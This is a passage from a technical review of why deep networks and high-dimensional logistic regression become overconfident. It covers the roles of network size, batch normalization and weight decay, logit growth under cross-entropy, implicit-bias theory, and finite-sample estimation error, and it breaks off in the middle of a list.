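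Tao and colleagues suspect that survivorship bias explains the earlier conclusion. Researchers tend to ignore architectures that perform badly, so they rarely compare small networks that are both inaccurate and badly calibrated. This may be true of comparisons between well-known networks, but it is a weak objection to the 2017 experiments, which deliberately varied size within one family and included the small networks. The choice of data set explains the disagreement better. Guo and colleagues varied size only on CIFAR-100, and the large study's results match theirs on its hardest data set.

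The large study also found no general trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Among CIFAR-10 networks with an accuracy above 90%, the more accurate ones were better calibrated, but across all networks there was no clear relation. The pattern among the accurate networks is probably due in part to a limit on ECE, since an overconfident network with 5% error can't have an ECE above 5%.

*It Is Likely That Your Loss Should be a Likelihood* (2020) reports that networks trained to predict a number and its uncertainty, rather than a class, also become more miscalibrated as their layers get wider. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because a network that fits its training data very closely underestimates the errors it will make on new data.

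Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2022) found that, unlike image networks, wider graph networks were generally better calibrated, up to a width beyond which the calibration error levelled off or rose slightly. All the networks it tested were underconfident with their published settings. If greater width raises confidence in these networks too, it would bring them closer to calibration, while it worsens the calibration of an overconfident image network. Consistent with this explanation, some of the graph networks switched from underconfidence to overconfidence when trained without early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-out data stops improving.

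Depth has been studied less than width. The designs in the large study differ in width and connections within a fixed overall structure, so the study provides little evidence about how calibration changes when a network goes from 14 layers to 110.

### Batch normalization

Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network. During training, it takes each channel (the output of one filter), subtracts the channel's mean $\mu$ over the current batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation:

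$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The network then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. When making predictions after training, it normally replaces the batch statistics with averages collected during training. The method speeds up training and helped make very deep networks practical.

Guo and colleagues trained a six-layer convolutional network with and without batch normalization. Batch normalization slightly improved accuracy but worsened calibration, and this held for every setting they tried for the normalized network, including low and high learning rates. They proposed no specific mechanism and wrote that it was hard to pinpoint how batch normalization affects a network's final predictions. One possible explanation is that it lets a network reduce its training loss further in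 the same number of passes, which would raise confidence for the same reason as in a larger network. The experiment can't separate this from a direct effect of normalization.

*Fixup Initialization* (2019) introduced a way of setting the starting weights that makes deep ResNets trainable without normalization. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer network initialized this way trained as fast as its batch-normalized counterpart but had a higher test error. The gap disappeared with stronger regularization. On a second data set with a similar gap, the networks without normalization also had a clearly lower training error, so batch normalization seems to have reduced overfitting in these experiments. The paper didn't measure calibration, but if overfitting causes overconfidence, one would expect batch normalization to improve calibration here. Its effect on calibration may depend on whether a network needs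 it to fit the training data.

Normalization can also change confidence by changing the scale of the signals. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, compare the denominator in the formula to the number by which temperature scaling divides the logits. They raised $\epsilon$ at prediction time in two trained image networks, which shrinks the normalized signals. This noticeably lowered the ECE on ordinary test images, though accuracy collapsed once $\epsilon$ was more than about a hundred times its default. They also replaced the normalization layers of a 20-layer ResNet with other types and retuned each version. Instance normalization, which uses statistics from a single image instead of a batch, gave better calibration but lower accuracy. That comparison used artificially corrupted images, so it doesn't test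 the 2017 claim about ordinary ones. Of the four factors, batch normalization has the weakest evidence behind it.

### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on the size of the weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$, to the training loss. In plain gradient descent, the penalty shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. By the time of the 2017 paper, researchers were using less weight decay, partly because batch normalization seemed to make it unnecessary. The best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth as much as those of previous years.

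Guo and colleagues trained 110-layer ResNets with different values of $\lambda$. The only other regularization was batch normalization and data augmentation, which trains the network on randomly altered copies of its images. Classification error was lowest at an intermediate value of $\lambda$ and rose on both sides of it. The ECE kept falling well past that value, so the most accurate setting left the network more overconfident than a larger $\lambda$ would have. The ECE rose slightly at the largest values, and they thought this might be because the penalty was strong enough to hamper the optimization.

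Weight decay probably improves calibration by keeping the weights small, which makes the logits smaller and lowers confidence. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) describes weight decay as a temperature for the softmax for this reason. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, add that the training cross-entropy can reach zero only if the weights grow without limit, and suggest that weight decay helps by holding this growth back.

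Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, work out the effect for the last layer, whose weights $W$ turn the network's features into logits. With learning rate $\eta$, one step of gradient descent is

$$W' = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,W - \eta\,\nabla L,$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy. For given features, the factor $1 - \eta\lambda$ divides the old logits by $\tau = 1/(1-\eta\lambda)$, which is a temperature slightly above 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.0005$, $\tau$ is only 1.00005. But over 10,000 steps, if the gradient of the cross-entropy did not push back, the logits would shrink to 61% of their size. In practice the weights settle where the two forces balance, and a larger $\lambda$ moves that balance towards smaller logits.

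Huang and colleagues studied graph networks, which were underconfident, so they improved calibration by reducing weight decay. On one citation network, changing the decay in the last layer improved the ECE far more than changing it in all layers, which also hurt accuracy. They conclude that weight decay affects confidence essentially through the last layer.

Batch normalization is a further reason to single out the last layer. If the weights just before a normalization layer double, the mean and standard deviation of the signals double too, and the normalized output stays the same. Weight decay on such a layer therefore can't shrink the logits directly. According to *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019), it mainly changes the effective learning rate, because without decay these weights grow, each update changes them by a smaller proportion, and training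 slows. The ResNets in the 2017 experiment had batch normalization, so weight decay may have lowered their confidence by shrinking the last layer's weights, by altering the course of the optimization, or both. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

Later work also found that more weight decay improves calibration, but within limits. Joo and Chung (2020), in *Revisiting Explicit Regularization in Neural Networks for Well-Calibrated Predictive Uncertainty*, varied the decay rate of a ResNet. Up to 0.001, ten times the usual rate, more decay improved both the test cross-entropy and the ECE. Above that, further gains in calibration came with lower accuracy, and from 0.003 upwards all the weights collapsed to zero. No usable rate shrank the logits as much as temperature scaling would have.

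Joo and Chung therefore penalized the size of the logits directly. For a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a penalty on their squared size lowered the ECE from 13.95% to 5.52% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%. For VGG-16, an older convolutional network without skip connections, the ECE fell from 16.9% to 10.8% and accuracy rose slightly. These results are good evidence that large logits were the immediate problem and that weight decay limits them indirectly.

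Increasing weight decay eventually stops improving calibration. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (2022) analyses logistic regression with the same kind of penalty and finds overconfidence when the penalty strength $\lambda$ is small and underconfidence when it is large. The 2017 statement that too much weight decay does not seem to harm calibration therefore describes the range tested in that study, where the networks were still overconfident.

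### Design or fit to the training data?

Of the four factors, only weight decay lowers confidence directly in a way that is well understood. The experiments on depth, width and batch normalization changed the design of a network and probably also how closely it fitted its training images. In the large study of widths, for example, Tao and colleagues used networks that had all been trained for 90 epochs, or passes over the data. After the same amount of training, a network with 64 filters per layer will usually have a lower training loss than one with 8. The rise in ECE from 3% to 8% could come entirely from that difference in training loss.

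Comparisons over the course of training suggest that capacity's effect on calibration depends heavily on how closely the network fits its training data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that the test ECE of a network large enough to fit its training set stayed close to that of a smaller network for about the first 500 batches, then rose above it. If capacity raised confidence regardless of fit, the two should have differed from the beginning.

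Morosini and colleagues kept the design fixed and changed only the optimizer, using their small CIFAR-10 networks with two hidden layers of 200 units. Of the five optimizers they compared, only Muon combined a training ECE near zero with severe overconfidence on test images. Muon evens out the size of its updates across directions in weight space. They trace the overconfidence to unusually large margins on the training data, where a margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. These networks were very shallow by 2017 standards, so severe overconfidence does not require great depth.

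## How cross-entropy keeps raising confidence once the training data are fitted

Training margins also grow under other optimizers, though Muon is an extreme case. Once a network classifies training examples correctly, raising its confidence in them can lower the loss indefinitely, because no finite margin brings the loss to zero. Guo and colleagues used this rise in confidence to explain the effect of network size. The same weights produce the logits for new inputs, so confidence rises there too, whether or not the predictions are right.

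### The gradient with respect to the logits

For one example with logits $z$ and true class $y$, the cross-entropy is

$$\ell = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the softmax probability $p_k$. The first term contributes $-1$ for the true class and nothing for the others. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y],$$

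the predicted probabilities minus the one-hot label, a vector with a one for the true class and zeros elsewhere. Take the logits 3, 1 and 0 again, with the first class true. The gradient is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042), so a step of gradient descent on the logits raises the first and lowers the other two. Doubling the logits shrinks the gradient to (−0.020, 0.018, 0.002) but leaves its signs unchanged. Softmax probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1 whenever the logits are finite, so the gradient never reaches zero. Squared error on a raw output is different, because a network can hit a target of 1 exactly and stop there.

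Now multiply all the logits by a number $c > 0$. The loss changes with $c$ at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dc}\,\ell(cz) = \sum_k p_k z_k - z_y,$$

where the $p_k$ are the probabilities after scaling. The sum is a weighted average of the logits. If $z_y$ is the largest logit, the average is below it, so a larger $c$ always means a lower loss. If some other logit is larger, the average approaches that logit as $c$ grows, and the loss eventually rises without limit. A training set that the network classifies perfectly therefore has no best scale, while a single misclassified example is enough to make the best scale finite.

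Enlarging the weights and biases of a network's last layer by the same factor scales up its logits without changing any predicted class. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) makes the same argument by splitting the logit vector into length and direction, and reports that the length grew during training.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 113 without weight decay. Once training accuracy reached 100%, the gradient aligned strongly with the direction that only scales up the logits. The task is artificial, but the measurement shows that scaling can dominate the updates in practice.

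### Gradient descent on separable data

For linear classifiers there is an exact description of what happens next. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analysed logistic regression without regularization on linearly separable data, meaning that some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. With labels $y_n = \pm 1$ and a small enough learning rate, the weights after $t$ steps are

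$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \lVert w\rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n\, w^\top x_n \ge 1 \text{ for all } n.$$

The vector $\hat w$ is the maximum-margin separator that a support vector machine finds. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all data sets and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest. So wherever training starts, the direction of the weights converges to that of $\hat w$ while their norm grows without bound.

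The shape of the loss determines both how fast the margins grow and the direction of the weights. An example with a large margin $m$ contributes a gradient of size about $e^{-m}$, so its margin grows according to $dm/dt = a e^{-m}$, and the solution is a logarithm of $t$. Because the gradient shrinks exponentially with the margin, the examples with the smallest margins outweigh all the others as the norm of the weights grows, and the weights become a combination of these few examples, the support vectors.

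The error in direction shrinks as $1/\log t$ for almost all data sets, and the training loss shrinks as $1/t$. Between a thousand steps and a million, the norm roughly doubles, the error in direction roughly halves, and the training loss falls about a thousandfold. But if $\hat w$ misclassifies even one test point, that point's logit grows in the wrong direction, and the test loss rises in proportion to $\log t$. Soudry and colleagues prove a matching theorem for cross-entropy with more than two classes.

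Noisy data can still be separable. If there are at least as many features as examples, and the examples are linearly independent, a linear classifier can fit any labels. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) studied this case with partly random labels in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. As gradient descent continues, the population cross-entropy goes to infinity, and the average squared distance between predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant. Every confidence tends to 100%, but some errors are unavoidable, so the ECE tends to the test error rate.

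### What carries over to deep networks

The same growth occurs in almost any architecture, because the training loss can approach zero only if some weights grow without limit. Batch normalization cancels the scale of the weights just before it, so in networks that use it, the growth must come from the last layer or from the multipliers that the normalization layers learn.

The result about direction carries over only in part. It applies to the last layer of a network if the features feeding into it have stopped changing and are separable. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) explains that a weaker form applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $\alpha$. ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. If training makes the loss of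 a homogeneous network small enough, the loss goes to zero and the direction of the weights converges to a stationary point of a margin-maximization problem. That point may not even be a local optimum, and the margin is measured relative to the norm of all the parameters, not as the distance between inputs and the decision boundary.

In 2022, these theorems did not cover ResNets because of their residual connections. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extended them to a class of networks that includes residual connections. The extension applies to an exponential loss and requires a strong condition on how well the network separates its training data.

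The optimizer also matters. Adam, for example, divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. In a small example, Soudry and colleagues found that it separated the data but did not converge to the maximum-margin direction. These theorems also describe the limit of endless training, and convergence is so slow that a real network may stop far from that limit. This matters less for calibration, because margins can be large enough to produce high confidence without being maximal.

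### Falling training loss, rising test loss

To isolate the effect of logit scale in a simplified example, suppose a two-class network classifies all its training examples and 95% of its test examples correctly, and that the predicted class's logit always exceeds the other by $z$. Its confidence is then $\sigma(z)$ on every example. The training NLL is $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$. A misclassified test example has a loss of $\ln(1+e^{z}) = z + \ln(1+e^{-z})$, so the test NLL is $\ln(1+e^{-z}) + 0.05z$.

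| Margin $z$ | Confidence | Training NLL | Test NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.313 | 0.36 |
| 2.94 | 95.0% | 0.052 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

Both losses fall until $z = 2.94$, where confidence equals test accuracy. Beyond that point the training loss keeps falling, but the test loss rises at a rate that approaches 0.05, the error rate, per unit of margin. This increase is all calibration error, because the predicted classes don't change. Raising $z$ from 6 to 10 lowers the training loss by less than 0.003 and raises the test loss by 0.20.

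### The training curves of real networks

Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with SGD and no regularization, far longer than is usual. Three points along the run show the same pattern:

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 400 | Epoch 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weight norm | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
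| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

The norm rose by 6.7 during an eightfold increase in training time and by 7.2 during the following tenfold increase, so it grew almost logarithmically. By the end, nearly all the validation loss presumably came from the 8.9% of images the network misclassified. If so, their average loss was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of roughly two in a million for the true class.

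Networks also overfit the NLL in training runs of ordinary length. Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which skips random blocks during training. When they cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 250, test error and test NLL both dropped immediately. The NLL then rose for the rest of training, while test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network's accuracy had improved to the detriment of its probabilities, and that overfitting in such networks appears in the probabilities rather than the classification error.

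Mukhoti and colleagues trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs and tracked the NLL separately for the images it classified correctly and incorrectly. The average test NLL and the ECE both rose markedly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 150. The NLL of the correctly classified test images continued to fall, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The predicted distributions grew more peaked in both groups, so the network was becoming more confident in its mistakes as well as in its correct answers.

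The average loss within each group can change because images move between groups. When accuracy improves, the easier mistakes leave the misclassified group, so its average loss can rise even if no single prediction gets worse. This can't explain the rise in NLL over the full test set, which contains the same images throughout.

Mukhoti and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to growing weights. To check, they compared the last layer's weight norm in a network trained with cross-entropy and in networks trained with focal loss, the alternative they propose. The cross-entropy network's norm started smaller but overtook the others between epochs 150 and 250, as the network was becoming miscalibrated. The timing fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The improvement Joo and Chung achieved by penalizing the logits directly is stronger evidence.

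In both ResNet runs, the test NLL began to rise after a cut in the learning rate. A probable reason is that smaller steps let SGD settle closer to a minimum of the training loss, so the network fits the last difficult training images and they no longer limit the scale of the logits.

### Why accuracy can improve meanwhile

The accuracy of a linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, but its test loss also depends on their length. Because the direction converges slowly, the boundary can keep improving long after training error reaches zero. By then most of the gradient comes from the training examples nearest the boundary, and moving the boundary away from them often helps the classifier label similar new examples correctly.

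Such improvements are usually too small to offset the growth in confidence. If the network in the simplified example went from $z = 2.94$ to $z = 10$ and its test error fell from 5% to 3%, the test NLL would still rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The error would have to fall to 2% to keep the NLL at 0.20. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using the validation loss to decide when to stop training if the goal is accuracy.

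Language models trained repeatedly on the same text behave similarly. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a model with a billion parameters trained for 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its NLL eventually rose on both the right and wrong options of multiple-choice questions, but the gap between the two kept widening. Choosing an answer only requires comparing the options, so performance could improve while the probabilities got worse.

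Scaling the logits doesn't seem necessary for the gain in accuracy. When Prieto and colleagues removed the scaling component from each update, their networks quickly learned to solve new arithmetic problems. With ordinary updates, the networks learned this only after a long delay or not at all.

The gain is also not guaranteed. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, simulated two overlapping classes with 972 training examples, 3,888 features and 10% of the labels flipped. Test error first fell, then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit. They also proved that for some data distributions, any linear classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially more data than one stopped at the right time. The flipped labels probably explain part of the difference from CIFAR-10, where few labels are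 wrong.

### What limits the growth

Computer arithmetic puts one limit on this rise in confidence. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) reports that standard software rounds the true class's gradient to zero once the margin (the log-odds the network gives the true class) exceeds about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, or 5.5 in the coarser bf16 format. These margins correspond to confidences of 99.99999% and 99.6%, so the rounding happens too late to keep most classifiers calibrated.

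Weight decay stops the growth earlier. Suppose the logit is $wx$ with a single weight $w$, every training input $x$ is $1$ or $-1$, and the label is always the sign of $x$. Adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ to the mean cross-entropy puts the minimum where $\sigma(-w) = \lambda w$. At $\lambda = 0.0005$, this gives $w = 5.83$ and a confidence of 99.7%. A confidence of 95% requires $\lambda = 0.017$, about 34 times as much, which could easily interfere with learning in a deep network.

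With Adam, the balance can occur at a much higher margin. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so the steps stay large as the gradients shrink, until the gradients become comparable to a small constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator. Barron and colleagues derive that with weight decay the margin then settles near $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, which is 18.4 for the usual $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. In small transformers trained on modular addition, with the rounding error corrected, the margins levelled off at the predicted values for a wide range of $\epsilon$. Without weight decay, they kept rising. Such confidence is harmless in a task with an exact rule, but it would be badly miscalibrated on ambiguous photographs.

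Stopping early limits the norm of the weights much as a penalty does. Wu and colleagues prove that $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ give weights similar to those from a penalty of strength $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. The two weight vectors are at most 45 degrees apart, and the ratio of their norms lies between 0.585 and 3.415. If the labels follow a logistic model and gradient descent is stopped at the right time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. But the right time depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so the theorem doesn't give a usable stopping rule.

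The epoch with the best calibration may not have the best accuracy. When Mukhoti and colleagues chose the epoch with the lowest validation ECE, their cross-entropy network's test ECE improved, but its test error was significantly higher. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues suggest instead stopping training when refinement error is lowest, then correcting the calibration.

A third option is to act on the logits themselves. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* holds the length of the logit vector constant during training. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, give a theory of the more common approach, a penalty on the logits. For two classes, let $z$ be the logit with its sign chosen so that positive values are correct. The loss for one example is

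$$\ell(z) = (1-\alpha)\ln(1 + e^{-z}) + \alpha f(z),$$

where $f$ is convex and symmetric around zero. With $\alpha = 0$ the loss falls forever as $z$ grows. With $\alpha > 0$ it has a minimum at some finite $z^*$, so training gathers the logits around $z^*$ instead of driving them to infinity. For $f(z) = z^2$ the target is 4.66 at $\alpha = 0.001$ and 2.81 at $\alpha = 0.01$, which correspond to confidences of 99% and 94%.

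The penalty also changes the direction of the weights. Beck and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed data, the weights follow Fisher's linear discriminant instead of the maximum-margin direction. Fisher's discriminant separates the class averages as widely as possible relative to the spread within the classes. In their simulations, this direction hardly depended on $\alpha$ once $\alpha$ was above zero, while the weight norm depended on it strongly. The strength of the penalty should therefore affect confidence much more than accuracy. When they trained a linear classifier on the fixed features of an 18-layer ResNet, accuracy jumped when $\alpha$ became positive and then levelled off, as predicted. The theory does not yet cover networks that learn their features together with the classifier.

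Label smoothing, which mixes each one-hot label with equal probabilities for all classes, is a special case. With two classes and a mixing weight of 0.1, the target probability for the labelled class is 0.95, and the best margin is 2.94. This is exactly right for the network in the simplified example, but the same setting would make a network with 90% test accuracy overconfident and one with 99% underconfident. It is impossible to tell which case applies from training examples the network has already fitted, so choosing the strength of the penalty requires held-out data.

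## Overconfidence from estimation error in models with few parameters

Overconfidence cannot come only from logits growing on perfectly fitted training data, because models too small to fit their training labels can be overconfident too. Bai and colleagues proved this for logistic regression under conditions that seem ideal for calibration. The model is correctly specified, there are far more examples than parameters, and the optimizer finds the exact minimum. The only remaining source of error is that the weights are estimated from a finite sample.

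### The theorem

Each input $x$ is a vector of $d$ independent standard normal features, and label 1 has probability $\sigma(w_\star^\top x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $w_\star$ is the vector of true weights. Minimizing the average cross-entropy over $n$ examples, without a penalty term, gives weights $\hat w$ and predictions $\sigma(\hat w^\top x)$.

Bai and colleagues let $d$ and $n$ go to infinity with $d/n$ approaching a constant $\kappa$ and the length of $w_\star$ fixed. The excess confidence at level $p$, written $\Delta_p$, is $p$ minus the actual frequency of label 1 among inputs with prediction $p$. If $\kappa$ is below some threshold, $\Delta_p$ converges to a positive number for every $p$ between 0.5 and 1, so the model is overconfident at all these levels. For small $\kappa$, the limit is $C_p\,\kappa$ plus smaller terms, with $C_p > 0$, so the excess is roughly proportional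 to the number of features per example. The average calibration error over all inputs is also of order $d/n$. An earlier general bound showed only that this error is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, without establishing whether the model is over- or underconfident.

### Two errors in the weights

The excess depends on the fitted weights only through their length and their angle $\theta$ to the true weights. With $\gamma = \lVert w_\star\rVert$ and $Z$ a standard normal variable,

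$$\Delta_p = p - \mathbb{E}_Z\!\left[\sigma\!\left(\frac{\gamma\cos\theta}{\lVert\hat w\rVert}\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + \gamma\sin\theta\; Z\right)\right].$$

All inputs $x$ with the same fitted logit $t = \sigma^{-1}(p)$ have the same component along $\hat w$, but their other components are random. Their true logit $w_\star^\top x$ is therefore normally distributed, with mean $t\,\gamma\cos\theta/\lVert\hat w\rVert$ and standard deviation $\gamma\sin\theta$.

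If $\hat w$ is too long, the mean true logit is smaller than $t$. An error in direction shrinks the mean further and spreads out the true logits. The sigmoid is concave above zero, so a true logit one unit above the mean raises the probability by less than a logit one unit below the mean lowers it. The smaller mean and the spread therefore both pull the actual frequency towards one half.

Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, worked out how large these errors are. In one of their settings there are 4,000 examples, 800 features and $\gamma^2 = 5$. Each fitted weight is then about 1.499 times the true one plus independent noise, and the noise has a standard deviation 0.949 times the root-mean-square size of the true weights. With 800 features, the noise vector is almost perpendicular to $w_\star$, so it both lengthens the fitted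 vector and tilts it. The fitted vector is $\sqrt{1.499^2 + 0.949^2} \approx 1.77$ times too long and points about 32 degrees away from the truth. Putting these numbers into the formula for a prediction of 0.9 gives:

| Fitted weights | Actual frequency of label 1 |
|---|---|
| Correct length and direction | 90% |
| 1.77 times too long, correct direction | 78% |
| Correct length, 32 degrees off | 81% |
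| 1.77 times too long and 32 degrees off | 69% |

With 8,000 examples instead of 4,000, the weights are 1.26 times too long and 22 degrees off, and the actual frequency is 81%. Doubling the data cuts the excess confidence by slightly more than half, from 21 points to about 9.5. Ten examples per feature are still far too few for calibrated predictions, although a common rule of thumb in medical statistics asks for about ten cases of the predicted event per feature.

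An overconfident model can still classify almost as well as the data allow. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* describes a case with ten examples per feature in which the unpenalized classifier is clearly overconfident but has a test error of 17.4%, compared with 17.3% for the best possible classifier based on the same data.

### Where the sign comes from

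For small $\kappa$, the fitted weights are approximately $(1 + a\kappa)\,w_\star$ plus perpendicular noise with squared length $b\kappa$, where $a$ and $b$ depend on $\gamma$ and on the activation $\sigma$. The mean true logit is then about $t\,[1 - \kappa(a + b/\gamma^2)]$, and the variance around it is about $b\kappa$. Expanding the formula for $\Delta_p$ to first order gives

$$C_p = \left(a + \frac{b}{\gamma^2}\right) t\,\sigma'(t) \;-\; \frac{b}{2}\,\sigma''(t).$$

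Bai and colleagues prove that $a + b/\gamma^2$ is always positive, so the first term is positive for every $t > 0$. The second term is positive wherever $\sigma$ is concave, and the sigmoid is concave for every $t > 0$. For the sigmoid with $\gamma = 1$, $a \approx 1.05$, $b \approx 4.84$, and $C_{0.9} \approx 1.34$. With 100 examples per feature, a confidence of 0.9 is therefore about 1.3 percentage points too high.

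This also shows how to get the opposite result. If the true probabilities follow an activation that curves strongly upwards at $t$, the second term can outweigh the first. Bai and colleagues' example is very close to

$$\sigma(z) = \frac12 + \frac{z - \sin z}{4\pi} \quad \text{for } |z| \le 2\pi,$$

with values of 0 below that range and 1 above it. They replaced cross-entropy with a loss matched to this activation, so that the true weights still minimize the expected loss. The curve is almost flat near zero and bends upwards until $z = \pi$. In simulations with $\gamma = 1$ the model was indeed underconfident, but only for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51. Since an increasing function that levels off at 1 must be concave somewhere above zero, no activation can make the model underconfident at every level. For ordinary classifiers the example matters little in practice, though it does rule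 out the idea that finite data always cause overconfidence.

### Why classical statistics missed it

In textbook theory, $d$ stays fixed as $n$ grows. The fitted weights are then approximately unbiased, and $\sqrt{n}\,\Delta_p$ approaches a normal distribution centred on zero, so the model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident.

The two results are compatible because they describe different parts of the same error. The length of the fitted weights varies by chance from sample to sample, which shifts $\Delta_p$ in either direction by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The systematic excess is of order $d/n$. With 10,000 examples, $\gamma = 1$ and a prediction of 0.9, the chance variation has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The systematic excess is below 0.1 points with 5 features, so the sign of $\Delta_p$ depends on chance, but it is about 2.6 points with 200 features.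 The systematic excess dominates once $d$ is well above $\sqrt{n}$, which is common in modern data sets even when examples far outnumber features.

The excess is also hard to detect from the training data. Medical statisticians measure it with the calibration slope, the factor by which a model's logits must be multiplied to best fit new outcomes. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. In the example with 4,000 observations and 800 features, the slope would be about 0.38. But on the training data, the slope of an unpenalized fit is always 1, because otherwise rescaling the weights could lower the training loss.

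Analysts without separate test data usually correct for overconfidence with the bootstrap. They refit the model on random resamples of the data, measure how much worse each refit does on the original sample than on its own resample, and subtract the average difference from the original model's apparent performance. In *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, Park and Lee (2026) prove that this correction can remain biased however many resamples the analyst draws. Each resample contains about 63% of the original patients, so each refit is tested partly on data it was trained on. If the features carry no information about the label, the true calibration slope is 0, but the bootstrap estimate is close to one half when $d/n$ is small. Park and Lee's alternative adjusts the logits of the original fit and needs no resampling.

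Planning a larger study can limit overconfidence, and some formulas calculate the sample size needed for a given expected calibration slope. According to *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), the formula by Riley and colleagues gives too small a sample size when the model separates the classes well, because it overestimates the slope.

### Simulations and real data

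Bai and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 100 features, $\gamma = 1$ and between 400 and 10,000 examples. The model was overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. The theoretical curves almost coincided with the simulated ones, so the theorem's limit is already a good approximation at 100 features.

Normally distributed features are a stronger assumption, but the results don't seem to depend much on it. Sur and Candès repeated their experiment with features that take the values 0, 1 and 2, like counts of a genetic variant, and found that the weights were inflated in the same way.

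Bai and colleagues trained a five-class logistic regression directly on the 3,072 pixel values of 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. It was overconfident on the test images, especially at high confidence. But a linear model of pixels is certainly wrong, and that alone can cause miscalibration, as in the example with two overlapping classes. They therefore drew new labels at random from the fitted model's probabilities, which made the model correct by construction, and trained again. The overconfidence became more severe, so it can occur without errors in the model's form. On the real labels, those errors may even have offset part of it.

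In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, using the wrong activation had little effect on its own. The model used a sigmoid, while the labels followed a probit curve, which has a very similar shape. As the number of examples per feature grew, overconfidence at a predicted probability of 0.75 levelled off at about 0.0011 instead of falling to zero.

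### More parameters with the same data

In logistic regression, the number of parameters equals the input dimension, so overconfidence of order $d/n$ could come from having more parameters or from having higher-dimensional inputs. Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models*, separated these effects with a random-features model, a network with one hidden layer in which the first-layer weights keep their random initial values and only the output weights are trained. Adding hidden units to this model adds parameters without changing the inputs. They used two examples per input dimension and labels so noisy that even predictions from the true probabilities have a 33% error rate.

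Without a penalty, calibration followed a pattern known as double descent. The excess at a confidence of 0.75 rose with the number of parameters, peaked where the model could just separate the training data, and then fell, though the model remained overconfident. At the peak the excess reached 0.25, the largest possible value in this model, so a prediction of 0.75 carried no information about the label. More parameters can therefore improve calibration when the number of examples stays the same, so overconfidence does not always increase with $d/n$. The large study by Tao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with network size on CIFAR-10, but it trained all layers of its networks, so the cause may differ.

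A well-chosen weight penalty removes the corresponding peak in test error. It did not remove the one in calibration:

- **Penalty chosen for the lowest test error.** The error fell steadily as the model grew, but the model was overconfident at every size, and its excess still peaked.
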